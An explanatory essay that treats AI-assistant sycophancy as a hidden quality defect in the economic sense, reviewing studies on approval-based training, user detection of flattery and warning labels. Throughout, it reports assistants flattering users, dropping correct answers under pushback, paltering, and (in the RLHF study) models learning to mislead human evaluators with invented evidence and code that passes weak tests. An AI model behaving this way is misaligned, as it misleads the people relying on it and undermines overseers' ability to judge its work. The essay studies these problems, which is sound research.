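# Sycophancy as a hidden quality defect in AI assistants: can consumers and markets detect it?

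## What are credence goods, and what is sycophancy?

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts or merits support. A sycophantic answer is a worse product than a candid one, but the user may never find out, because it looks like a good answer and is more pleasant to read. Economists use the term "credence good" for a product whose quality the buyer cannot reliably judge even after using it. They developed the idea for car repairs and medical treatment.

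### Three kinds of goods

The classification goes back to the economist Phillip Nelson, who in 1970 sorted the qualities of a product by when the buyer learns about them. A search good is a product whose quality a buyer can judge before purchase, and an experience good is one whose quality becomes clear through use. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates the distinction with two examples. The style of a dress is a search quality, since the shopper sees it before paying. The taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality, since the shopper can't judge it until the first meal.

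Buyers have more power over sellers when they can check quality before they buy. A shop that advertises a silk dress but stocks a polyester one usually gains little, because shoppers can inspect the dress before paying. A canner can fool a customer once, because the customer has to eat the food to judge it. For experience qualities like this, the customer's main control is whether to buy the brand again. In Nelson's account, a sensible shopper tries a handful of brands and then stays with the best. That works only because the shopper can accurately judge each tin after eating from it.

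Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the third class, credence goods, and car repair became the standard example. Suppose a car will not start because of a loose cable, which would take ten minutes to fix. The mechanic finds the cable but tells the owner that the starter motor has failed, fits a new one and charges for it. The car starts, so the owner leaves satisfied and perhaps recommends the garage to a neighbour. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, note that a customer in her position can judge afterwards whether the repair was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary.

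Neither a good result nor a bad one proves whether an expert was honest. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, points out that new brake shoes work just as well whether or not the old ones were faulty, and that a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up.

According to Chiu and Karni, two features of the trade make this possible. Only the seller knows what the customer needs, and it is cheaper to have the same person diagnose and fix the fault. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, a survey by Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), distinguishes three ways a seller can exploit this position. Overtreatment is replacing a starter motor that didn't need replacing. Overcharging is billing for a new motor without fitting one. Undertreatment is making a cheap fix when the car needed an expensive one, which is the easiest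 for a customer to catch because the car still doesn't run. The survey opens with the familiar advice to ask the mechanic for the replaced part. The old part shows that the garage replaced something, but a customer who can't tell a worn part from a sound one can't use it to check whether the replacement was needed.

Whether something is a credence good depends on the buyer as well as the product. Dulleck and Kerschbamer remark that a customer who can make the diagnosis herself may face no credence problem at all. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was one third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The comparison is suggestive at best, because doctors may differ from other people in other ways, such as their health. Chiu and Karni describe a field experiment on taxi rides in Athens that gives cleaner evidence,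 because the researchers varied what the passenger seemed to know. Drivers took passengers who appeared not to know the best route on significantly longer detours.

Sellers of credence goods don't necessarily cheat. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show in a formal model that competition can keep experts honest if three conditions hold: customers are alike, a customer who has had a diagnosis is in effect committed to having the repair done there, and either the customer can verify what the expert did or the law makes the expert liable for an inadequate repair. Chiu and Karni let customers differ in how burdensome they find a second opinion, and their model market has no equilibrium without fraud. The two sides disagree about which assumptions resemble real markets, but both accept that a customer's satisfaction is very weak evidence that the expert was honest.

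### Akerlof's used cars

The best-known argument about hidden quality, Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), slightly predates the term credence good. It starts from markets in which buyers cannot judge individual items and go by some average instead. A seller who offers better quality bears the full cost but raises the average only a little, and most of the gain goes to the other sellers. Sellers therefore have little incentive to supply quality, and it tends to fall.

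His worked example shows that hidden quality can stop all trade. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and would-be buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all the cars have the same price. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell. Those cars have an average quality of one half, which is worth three quarters to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. Lowering the price does not help, because owners withdraw the better cars as it falls. At any price *p*, the average quality is *p*/2, so the average car is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is less than *p*. No car is sold, although buyers value each car more than its owner does.

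The weak reward carries over to credence goods, but a used car differs from them in what the buyer can learn after the sale. In Akerlof's account, an owner gets a good idea of a car's quality by driving it for a while, which is why the seller knows more than the buyer. The buyer of a lemon learns about it the same way, and can then complain, warn friends or avoid the dealer. But someone who buys a starter motor they didn't need won't discover this by driving for another year. A warranty doesn't protect them either, because a claim requires a failure that both parties can observe, and being needless doesn't make a repair fail.

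Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, liken AI services more to car repair than to used cars. A user may read an answer, act on it and still not know whether it was correct, or whether a much better answer was possible. They credit the idea to Biermann and colleagues, whose 2022 experiments indicated that people can perceive algorithmic advice as a credence good even after repeated use. They focus on errors and invented facts, though, and flattery is a somewhat different defect. They also note that an AI provider might not tailor its treatment to each customer as a doctor or a mechanic does. On this point sycophancy seems closer to car repair than their own example does, since a sycophantic assistant's errors depend on what the particular user has just said.

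### What counts as sycophancy

In everyday English, sycophancy is a human vice. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which develops a questionnaire to measure how sycophantic an AI system appears, compares the entries in five popular dictionaries and finds recurring themes of obsequiousness, insincerity, deference to the powerful and the hope of personal gain. Most AI researchers leave out the motives and define sycophancy by the answers a system produces. According to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), early work used the term for a tendency to put agreement with the user ahead of truth. Later work widened it to cover the user's self-image. The definition is still unsettled, and the questionnaire began with nine candidate facets, including hedging and excitement as well as agreement.

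Factual sycophancy is endorsing a user's false claim, or dropping a correct answer when the user objects. Suppose a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell and the assistant correctly answers 1989. The user objects that he is fairly sure it was 1991, but offers no evidence. The assistant apologises and confirms 1991. The user could check the date in an encyclopaedia in a minute.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines the simpler form using three symbols: *c* is the user's claim, *y* is the assistant's answer and *y\** is the true answer. The assistant agrees sycophantically when *y* = *c* but *c* ≠ *y\**, as when a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the assistant agrees. If the user had said 6, agreeing would be correct. An assistant that contradicted everybody would therefore be no more honest than one that agreed with everybody. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* instead defines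 sycophancy as a tendency to change a factual answer in response to the user's opinion. This definition fits the Berlin Wall case well, but read strictly, it would also count an assistant that gives way to a user who is right.

Social sycophancy is unwarranted affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. There is usually no reference answer to check the affirmation against. Suppose a user writes that she skipped her sister's wedding because the seating plan put her beside a former boyfriend, and that her sister is now not speaking to her. She asks whether she was wrong. The assistant replies that she honoured her own boundaries, that this takes courage, and that people who love her will come to understand. Many people who heard the story would still think the reply had left something out.

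*ELEPHANT* (2025), a test for this kind of behaviour, explains it using the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the value people derive from their self-image, which others can preserve or threaten. An assistant can preserve the user's face by offering empathy or agreement, or by avoiding whatever would challenge it. *ELEPHANT* defines social sycophancy as doing either to excess. The test scores replies on four dimensions, which *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, lists as validation, indirectness, framing and moral. The wedding reply would probably do badly on most of them. It comforts the user, never says outright that missing the wedding may have been a mistake, and assumes that the user had to defend themselves against the seating plan. Much of the fault is in what the assistant left out, which is harder to spot than a false date.

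### Blatant and subtle flattery

Sycophancy can also be classified by what a reader needs in order to recognise it, and this distinction is independent of the first. Blatant flattery is sycophancy that an ordinary reader recognises from a single reply. An example is when a user proposes to put his savings into a restaurant that serves only ice cubes and the assistant calls the plan visionary. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 became notorious for such replies.

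People can detect subtle flattery only by comparing an answer with another answer, another framing or an outside judgement. In the wedding example, the reply might pass for kindness when read alone. But suppose the sister opens the same assistant that evening, describes the quarrel from her side, and is assured just as warmly that her hurt is justified and that she was right to withdraw. Each reply is plausible, but together they suggest that the assistant's view of the quarrel depended on who was asking. Neither sister is likely to see the other's reply. Similarly, no one can judge a remark that a short story is "really strong" without reading the story or knowing that the assistant wrote much the same about the last ten.

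*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) makes a related distinction, taken from Ye and colleagues, between explicit sycophancy, which states a positive evaluation, and implicit sycophancy, which works through validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. The two distinctions overlap a good deal, but explicit/implicit describes the wording of the reply, whereas blatant/subtle describes the information a reader needs to recognise the sycophancy. A reply can therefore be explicit and still subtle, as the remark about the short story is. The same applies to factual claims, since an apology for having said 1989 looks absurd to a reader who remembers the year but ordinary to one who does not.

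### How approval enters training

Unlike a garage that chooses to overtreat its customers, an AI assistant can come to flatter users without anyone at the company wanting it, because developers train or select models using user approval signals (ratings, preference choices or usage data). In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the usual Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. If people pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 60 times in 100, the reward model learns to give agreement a bonus of about 0.4 (the natural logarithm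 of 60/40), and training then pushes the assistant towards agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who examined existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that, to a first approximation, training makes an assistant more sycophantic when answers that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than answers that do not. In the paper's computational experiments, such gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration tried. The paper also derives a penalty on agreement that would cancel the effect, but a developer has to know about the bias before correcting for it, and the approval data alone will not reveal it.

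A car owner who is happy with a needless starter motor pays the mechanic and perhaps recommends the garage, but a user who is happy with an assistant's flattering answer may also supply data used to train the next version. Several experiments have found that users rate such answers higher. Buyers can correct the defect only if someone can tell flattery from good advice, whether users themselves, readers of other people's conversations or professional testers. The remaining questions are who can see the defect and whether anyone who sees it changes what people buy.

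## Which parts of an assistant's honesty can a user check?

Nelson's classification applies to individual qualities of a product, so one reply from an assistant can contain all three kinds. Suppose a teacher wants to leave her job and open a cargo bike rental shop. She gives an assistant her business plan and asks for its opinion. The assistant replies that the idea is inspired and that she is a born entrepreneur. It adds that people in her country spend €400 million a year on cargo bikes and concludes that the plan is sound. It does not mention that the plan assumes customers will rent four out of five bikes every day of the year, including in January.

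The teacher notices the praise as soon as she reads it. If she finds it cloying, she can discount it or try another assistant. If the assistant has a free version, she can judge its tone before paying, which makes tone a search quality. Otherwise she discovers it in use. It is harder for her to tell whether she deserves the praise, because that depends on whether the plan is any good.

She can look up the market figure, perhaps in a trade association's report. This might take ten minutes, and many users wouldn't bother, but it takes no special training. For a user who is willing to check, the accuracy of the figure is an experience quality. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI services in general. Users can usually observe price, speed and interface, but may not notice that a program fails in unusual cases, or that legal advice which persuades a non-lawyer is wrong.

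A correct figure can still mislead. The €400 million covers bike sales across a whole country, so it is weak evidence about rentals in one town. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured paltering, empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims in an assistant before and after training on human feedback. After the training, more than 80 per cent of replies got the top satisfaction rating, but all four faults were more frequent in a test on shopping advice. If the teacher checks the figure and finds it correct, she may trust the rest of the reply more than she should.

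### Why the verdict stays hidden

A user can't look up whether her plan for a shop is sound. The answer depends on a forecast of demand, a judgement about how much risk someone with her savings should take, and a view of whether she would run the shop well. Two honest advisers could disagree about all three, so she can't mark the assistant's verdict right or wrong as she could a date.

People may learn little about an adviser if nobody shows them the right answer, even when one exists. Biermann, Horton and Walter tested this in an online experiment with 1,263 participants (*Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, 2022; revised analysis in *Advised by an Algorithm*, 2025). For each of 16 images, participants had 60 seconds to guess the number of dots, which ranged from 942 to 3,084. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their guess, earning more the closer they came. The algorithm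 counted the dots in three patches near the edge and scaled up. Because the dots were denser in the middle, its estimates were systematically too low.

One group of 324 people received only the estimates. On average, they moved their guesses closer to the algorithm's estimate in every round, and they did not learn to move away from it. Their revised guesses were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5. A second group of 312 saw the true number after each round, and their typical error was a factor of about 1.6. (These factors are converted from the paper's average distances in natural logarithms, 0.90 and 0.48.) A third group of 314 saw how the algorithm chose its patches. They followed its advice less, but their guesses did not improve and may have become worse. They seem to have realised that the advice was biased without knowing how to correct for it. Similarly, if the teacher read a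 warning that assistants tend to flatter, she might know to discount the verdict but not by how much.

In 2022 the three economists concluded that algorithms have traits of a credence good. The 2025 version moves that argument to an appendix and warns that such results depend heavily on the task. The caution is justified. In the group without further help, the algorithm was closer to the truth than participants' average first guess in 14 of the 16 rounds, so relying on it was often sensible. Some participants also noticed the fault, including one who wrote that the algorithm "consistently underestimated the number of dots". The experiment shows that many people will keep following a biased adviser when they get no feedback, but it doesn't show that they couldn't have detected the bias.

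The dot algorithm's errors were probably easier to detect than sycophancy because they didn't depend on the participant's own guess. Anyone with a good eye had a chance to notice that the estimates were consistently low. A sycophantic assistant's verdict does depend on the user's opinion. The teacher already thinks her plan is good, so when the assistant agrees, she has no discrepancy to notice.

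She also sees only one reply. A candid assistant would have asked how many people hire a cargo bike in January, and she might then have redone her calculations. The reply she received doesn't mention winter, so it contains no false statement about it. She would notice the omission only if she thought of the question herself, in which case she would need the assistant less.

The consequences of an assistant's advice arrive late and are hard to interpret. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of delay by simulating shoppers who ask a chatbot for advice. The chatbot can see the features and prices of three products, and the shopper has to ask about them. Each shopper's real benefit was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the shopper's requirement, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on the price. Training the chatbot on ratings from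 the end of each conversation raised satisfaction steadily but pushed the average real benefit below zero, so shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the shopper wanted 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the products had it when none did. When raters saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving their ratings, satisfaction and real benefit rose together. Another language model played the shoppers during training, but *RLHS* reports that people in an online study also did better with the chatbot trained on outcomes.

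A television buyer can discover the set's true resolution after delivery, but the teacher may need two years to learn whether her shop will survive. She might blame a failure on a wet summer or the landlord, and a success may be luck despite the assistant's carelessness. She will probably open only one such shop, so she can't average over many attempts.

Finally, she wants the verdict to be true, which gives her little reason to look for faults in it. Agreement alone may not make her trust the assistant, however. *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) found in a laboratory experiment that demand for advice was no higher when it matched what participants already had reason to believe, and that the match hardly affected their opinion of its quality. People have much less hope invested in a laboratory guess than in a plan to change careers, so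 this result may not apply to her. The experiment also found that advice influenced participants' guesses whatever they thought of its quality, so the teacher might act on the verdict even if she has doubts about the assistant.

How much people pay for advice is not a reliable guide to its quality either. In two stock-forecasting experiments in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), participants offered the most for an algorithm's advice, although its forecasts were no better than the alternatives.

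### Wrong answers that look right

Even the parts of a reply that a user can check take time to check, and a persuasive reply may take longer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after training the model on human feedback or a stand-in for that feedback. In a reading task, 35 experienced readers saw which of two answers about a long passage the model chose, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

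Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the evaluators approved their outputs more often. In the programming task, they accepted 30 per cent of wrong programs before training and 48 per cent after it. The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, and in one of them acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41 to 65 per cent. In that version, the evaluators misjudged 58.5 per cent of all outputs, which is worse than chance. They spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so the errors did not come from reduced effort. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, and the trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the simple tests people tend to write.

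Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary training causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model, which scored the answers during training, never received the passage. The model being trained was given only a short opening extract, which in roughly 87 per cent of cases was too little to answer the question. It could hardly learn to answer correctly from this, so it's not surprising that it learned to sound convincing instead. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that this has already happened in products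 trained on user feedback.

The critique is mostly about how the models came to produce persuasive errors, and it gives no reason to doubt that the evaluators accepted them. Wen and colleagues could score these judgements in the reading task because earlier readers, working without a time limit, had established the correct answers. So people could find the errors with enough time, but many couldn't in three minutes. Whether a quality is hidden depends partly on how long the buyer will spend checking, and a teacher who has just received good news may not spend even three minutes.

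### Where the comparison with mechanics and doctors fails

A mechanic who recommends a needless starter motor earns money by fitting it. The assistant has no similar sale to make, because the teacher pays the same subscription whether it praises or criticises her plan, and it does not offer to run the shop. Flattery is closest to undertreatment, since the teacher needed criticism and did not get it. But a driver can tell that a car was undertreated when it still won't start, while the teacher leaves the conversation feeling that she has received full service.

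Some standard remedies therefore don't work. A driver can have one garage diagnose the fault and another repair it, so that the first gains nothing from exaggerating. This doesn't help the teacher, because the assistant only gives a diagnosis. A driver also benefits from proof that the garage did the work it billed for. The teacher already has a complete record of the service, which is the text on her screen, but she can read all of it and still not know whether the verdict was warranted.

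The other difference is that the buyer enjoys the defect. A driver who learns that he paid for a needless starter motor will be angry. The teacher got some pleasure from being called a born entrepreneur, and might choose the same assistant again even if she knew that it praised everyone. Remedies for fraud assume that buyers would reject the bad product if they could recognise it, but users who recognise flattery may not reject it.

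Organic food may be a better comparison than car repair. Biermann and colleagues distinguish "classical" credence goods, where an expert knows what the customer needs, from "label" credence goods, which have a hidden attribute that the customer never detects. They place algorithmic advice in the second group. Someone eating an organic egg can't taste how the farmer kept the hens, but an inspector can visit the farm. Sycophancy resembles both kinds. What counts as a good reply depends on the user, as with a classical credence good, but the tendency to flatter is a hidden attribute of the product that an outsider can examine.

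### Who can check after all

An accountant who has read fifty retail plans would probably notice the January assumption within minutes. For her, the soundness of the verdict is close to an experience quality, although she can't be certain how the shop will do. But even experts miss errors. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues were experienced programmers, and they still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Most people who ask an assistant whether a plan is sound ask because they can't judge it themselves.

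A second opinion is much easier to get from an assistant than from a garage. The teacher can paste her plan into three other assistants in five minutes. If one of them asks about January, she has learned something useful. If all of them approve, she has learned less than it seems, because the four assistants may share a bias toward flattery if their companies trained them on similar approval data.

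She could also reverse the framing by opening a new conversation, saying that a friend wrote the plan and that she suspects it is weak, and asking for an opinion. If the assistant now calls the plan unrealistic, its verdict depended on what she seemed to want. Some Reddit users describe checks of this kind, and testers use paired prompts to do the same on a large scale. The teacher still doesn't know whether the plan is sound, because either verdict could be right, but she has learned not to rely on this assistant to tell her. The test requires no knowledge of business, so the assistant's dependence on framing is an experience quality for anyone who thinks of running it. However, a user who is happy with the first reply has little reason to think of it.

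Organisations can go further because they can repeat the test as often as they like. Unlike a garage diagnosing a car, an assistant can answer the same question a hundred times. A bank choosing an assistant for its small-business advisers could get some evidence of the quality of each assistant's verdicts before buying. It could take 200 old loan applications whose outcomes it knows, remove the names, and count how many of the failed businesses each assistant calls sound. Biermann and colleagues recommend audits of this sort, including controlled experiments before an organisation adopts a system, because they doubt that individual users can supply the oversight. A later update to the assistant could make the bank's results out of date.

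Feedback can also help individuals. With another 302 participants, Biermann and colleagues alternated images that suited the algorithm with images that misled it, explained how it worked, and revealed the true number after every round. Participants followed the advice more closely when it was good. So people can learn when to trust an adviser if they understand its weakness and soon see the right answers. The bank can get such answers from its old loan files, but the teacher has no similar source.

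The classification therefore changes with the buyer:

| Quality of the reply | Ordinary user | Expert in the subject | Organisation that tests before buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusive tone | Search with a free trial, otherwise experience | Same as for the ordinary user | Search |
| Accuracy of the market figure | Experience, if the user looks it up | Experience | Search, as an error rate over many questions |
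| Relevance of the figure to the plan | Mostly credence | Experience | Search, if experts grade the replies |
| Soundness of the verdict | Credence | Mostly experience | Search for the average over old cases, credence for a single new plan |
| Dependence of the verdict on framing | Credence, or experience for a user who reverses the framing | Same as for the ordinary user | Search |

The credence label fits a single verdict for a single non-expert very well, but it fits the assistant as a product less well, because an organisation with enough test cases can measure the assistant's general tendency to flatter. The bank's results would help the teacher only if the bank published them and she read them and cared about them.

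## Do people notice sycophancy in their own conversations?

Until someone publishes results like the bank's, the teacher with the cargo bike plan has to notice the flattery herself. Praise is easy to recognise, but biased judgement is harder because she has to realise that the assistant would have approved of a worse plan too. Resisting the reply's influence is a separate ability, so she may dismiss the compliment and still end the conversation more confident than the plan deserves.

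Sycophancy blindness means failing to notice sycophancy in one's own conversation when outside readers can identify it in the same transcript. To demonstrate it, researchers need both the user and an outsider to assess the conversation, with the user reporting nothing unusual and the outsider finding sycophancy. The user's report alone proves little, because the conversation may not have been sycophantic.

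### Novices with two chatbots

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) came close to such a test. It asked 24 students to repair two faulty programs with the help of two chatbots. One program trained a machine-learning model to identify people with high incomes, the other to predict the quality of wine, and each contained four planted mistakes. For example, one group in the income data outnumbered the other by ten to one. A model that put everybody in the larger group would be useless but right about 91 per cent of the time, so a novice who looked only at accuracy might think it worked. The students knew the basic vocabulary of machine learning but weren't fluent in it, so they were likely to have misconceptions like this.

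Before either chatbot replied, another model with access to the solutions inferred any misconceptions behind the student's message. The high-sycophancy chatbot then endorsed the misconception, while the low-sycophancy chatbot corrected it. The researchers intended the two to be indistinguishable when the student had made no mistake. Each student used both chatbots, one for each of two programs.

The students' models improved significantly when they used the low-sycophancy chatbot, but not when they used the sycophantic one. They relied on both to a similar degree, but they over-relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4 per cent of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3 per cent with the other. Quizzes before and after the tasks showed that the students also corrected fewer of their misconceptions with the sycophantic chatbot.

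Bo and colleagues measured detection with a questionnaire and with interviews after the experiment. The students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. In the interviews, 17 of the 24 students (71 per cent) said they had detected no difference. Because the sample was so small, the share among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 85 per cent.

A student could also have noticed sycophancy without telling the two chatbots apart, if both seemed too agreeable. A student who did see a difference may not have known what it was. The researchers deliberately made tone a poor clue. In their illustration of the low-sycophancy chatbot, the reply calls the student's suggestion a great idea and then corrects it. The chatbots differed in whether they agreed with a mistake, and a student who believed the mistake had no obvious way to notice that.

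Unlike the teacher, the students got feedback. They could run the program after a change and look at its scores, but most of them still couldn't tell the chatbots apart. The scores were hard to interpret because the researchers hadn't said which score to improve. A student who did badly with one chatbot could also blame the program, since each chatbot came with a different one.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that novices can miss subtle factual sycophancy even when it makes their work worse. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the low-sycophancy chatbot was given a list of the student's misconceptions, compiled with the solutions at hand. No commercial assistant has such a list. The measured effect on performance comes from comparing this chatbot with a deliberately sycophantic one. The difference between two commercial products is probably smaller, which would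 make it less harmful but also harder to notice.

### What larger groups could tell apart

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) offers some support for *Invisible Saboteurs*. It compared an assistant's ordinary behaviour with several personas, some of them sycophantic and one objective. Participants' ratings did not distinguish the ordinary assistant from the sycophantic personas. The paper suggests this is partly because the ordinary assistant was already substantially sycophantic. If so, many users may never have used a candid assistant that they could compare with their own.

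Participants' agreement with the statement under discussion shifted in a more negative direction with the objective persona than with the ordinary assistant, but a single user can't observe a difference between group averages. Participants' confidence rose by an average of 0.382 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly between personas, so a user who feels surer after a conversation can't tell from that whether the assistant flattered her or gave her good reasons.

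Participants did better in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), where as a group they could perceive the difference between a sycophantic chatbot and a neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed users' views and reasoning, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The study used participants' perceptions as one of two checks that the chatbots behaved as designed, and the chatbots passed that check.

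This doesn't conflict with the result for the novices, because an assistant that agrees with everything a user says is plainly different from one that never takes a side, whereas the two debugging chatbots differed only when the student was wrong. Noticing agreement is also easier than noticing that it is unearned. If asked, the teacher would say the assistant supported her plan, and she might add that it did so because the plan is good.

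Some biased judgement cannot be detected by reading the conversation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an ordinary chatbot was 28.7 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration if it favoured the option that the participant already leaned towards. For a chatbot that the researchers had made more sycophantic, the difference was 58.7 points.

Suppose people ask such a chatbot whether to rent or buy a home. If it mentions the freedom to move in 60 per cent of its replies to people leaning towards renting, a gap of 28.7 points means it mentions this in only about 31 per cent of its replies to people leaning towards buying. A buyer who reads a reply without that point sees nothing wrong, since any short answer leaves something out. An outside reader of the same transcript wouldn't notice a problem either. The researchers could see the pattern because they had conversations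 from many people with different leanings.

"Sycophancy blindness" is the wrong term for this case, because the user hasn't overlooked anything in front of her. Someone who overlooks a visible fault might learn to look for it, but this pattern exists only across conversations, so she can't find it by reading more carefully.

### Users who caught it

Many people nevertheless say they have caught an assistant flattering them. In *AI Sycophancy*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied what Reddit users with and without technical expertise write about the experience. Some users compare answers from several assistants. Others test an assistant with material they already understand, or watch for contradictions between its answers.

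Each of these checks gives the user a comparison that a single reply doesn't provide. A novelist might submit a chapter she knows is poor and see whether the assistant praises it. If it does, she knows the praise is undeserved and has a reason to distrust what it says about the next chapter. The test exposes flattery without making her better at recognizing it, and the teacher could do much the same by presenting her plan as a friend's.

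The Reddit discussions show that ordinary users can notice sycophancy, but they don't show how many do, because only people who have noticed an assistant's flattery discuss it. If ten million people use an assistant and one in a hundred notices that it flatters, those 100,000 people could fill a forum with complaints while the other 9.9 million remain unaware.

The Reddit sample can't show that users usually miss sycophancy either. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites Noshin and colleagues for the claim that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens. That may well be true, but people who didn't notice it didn't post about it, so researchers can't count them by reading Reddit. To estimate the share of users who notice, researchers have to recruit users before knowing who noticed, as Bo and colleagues did on a small scale. Even a user who posts about one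 flattering reply may have accepted dozens of others.

A user who has caught an assistant being sycophantic once may also overestimate her ability to spot it. The blogger Sean Goedecke finds crude flattery repellent, but argues that this makes people like him immune only to clumsy sycophancy. He thinks the best way to flatter clever people is to disagree with them. The assistant raises an objection that sounds serious but that the user can answer by clarifying her idea, and she comes away feeling that she welcomes criticism and has survived it. This is Goedecke's observation, based partly on his own use of AI models on drafts, not a measured result. His warning is still plausible, because a user who treats praise as the sign of sycophancy may conclude from an objection that the assistant is candid.

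### Warning labels

People who don't notice sycophancy on their own could be told about it. Legislators are considering labels for chatbots, particularly to protect minors, and *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such labels work. Each of the 2,610 participants in the final sample had been through a dispute, such as one over excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable, and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot had instructions to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

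All participants talked to the same sycophantic chatbot, and only the banner above the conversation varied. One group saw no banner. A second saw a notice that the chatbot was AI, not human. A third read that it might agree with and validate them even when they were wrong. A fourth saw the same warning, plus a statement that this behaviour had been shown to harm people's social relationships and well-being. Participants then rated the chatbot, and said how right they had been and whether they should apologise or otherwise repair the damage.

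The notice that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any measure. The two warnings about sycophancy slightly lowered participants' trust in the chatbot, their opinion of its objectivity and their willingness to return to it. The paper reports these effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The largest was a *d* of −0.18, for moral trust in the group that read the shorter warning. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random participant who saw no notice or warning would trust the chatbot more than a random participant who read the shorter warning about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the warning had no effect. For perceived objectivity, *d* was −0.11 with either warning, or about 53 times in 100.

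Neither warning label had a significant effect on how far participants believed they were in the right in their dispute or on their intention to repair the relationship. Participants who saw a label also felt as understood, validated and cared for as those who didn't. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between perception and influence, and that labels may give a false sense of protection.

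The evidence for that gap is stronger for the intention to repair than for the belief that one is in the right. Before the experiment, the researchers set a *d* of 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, and decided to treat a label as ineffective only if the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded a benefit of that size. The longer warning met this standard for the intention to repair. Its estimated effect was almost zero (−0.01), and the interval included benefits of no more than 0.09. The warnings reduced the belief that one is in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09, and the intervals included reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so a benefit of 0.15 cannot be ruled out. These estimates are only slightly smaller than the 0.11 for perceived objectivity, so a larger experiment might find that the labels shift both measures by a similar small amount.

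It is also unclear why the warnings lowered ratings. They may have helped people recognise flattery in their own conversations, or people may simply have believed the banner and marked the chatbot down. No participant saw a sycophancy warning above a candid chatbot, so the results don't show which explanation is right. If a warning lowered a candid chatbot's ratings just as much, it would have made people more suspicious without helping them recognise flattery. A market needs buyers who can recognise flattery, because general suspicion hurts honest developers as much as flattering ones.

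A different kind of label had a much larger effect on a chatbot's influence, though in an experiment on political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a position on one of 60 policy issues. Without a label, the conversation moved people's attitudes 12.6 points towards the position on a 0-to-100 scale. With a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, the shift was 13.1 points. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and the order to hide its purpose. Their attitudes moved only 6.3 points.

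The AI label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98 per cent of every group knew this, including those who saw no label. Participants who saw the longer disclosure also learned which way the chatbot would push. This led them to argue back more and rate the conversation as more manipulative, but about half of the persuasive effect remained.

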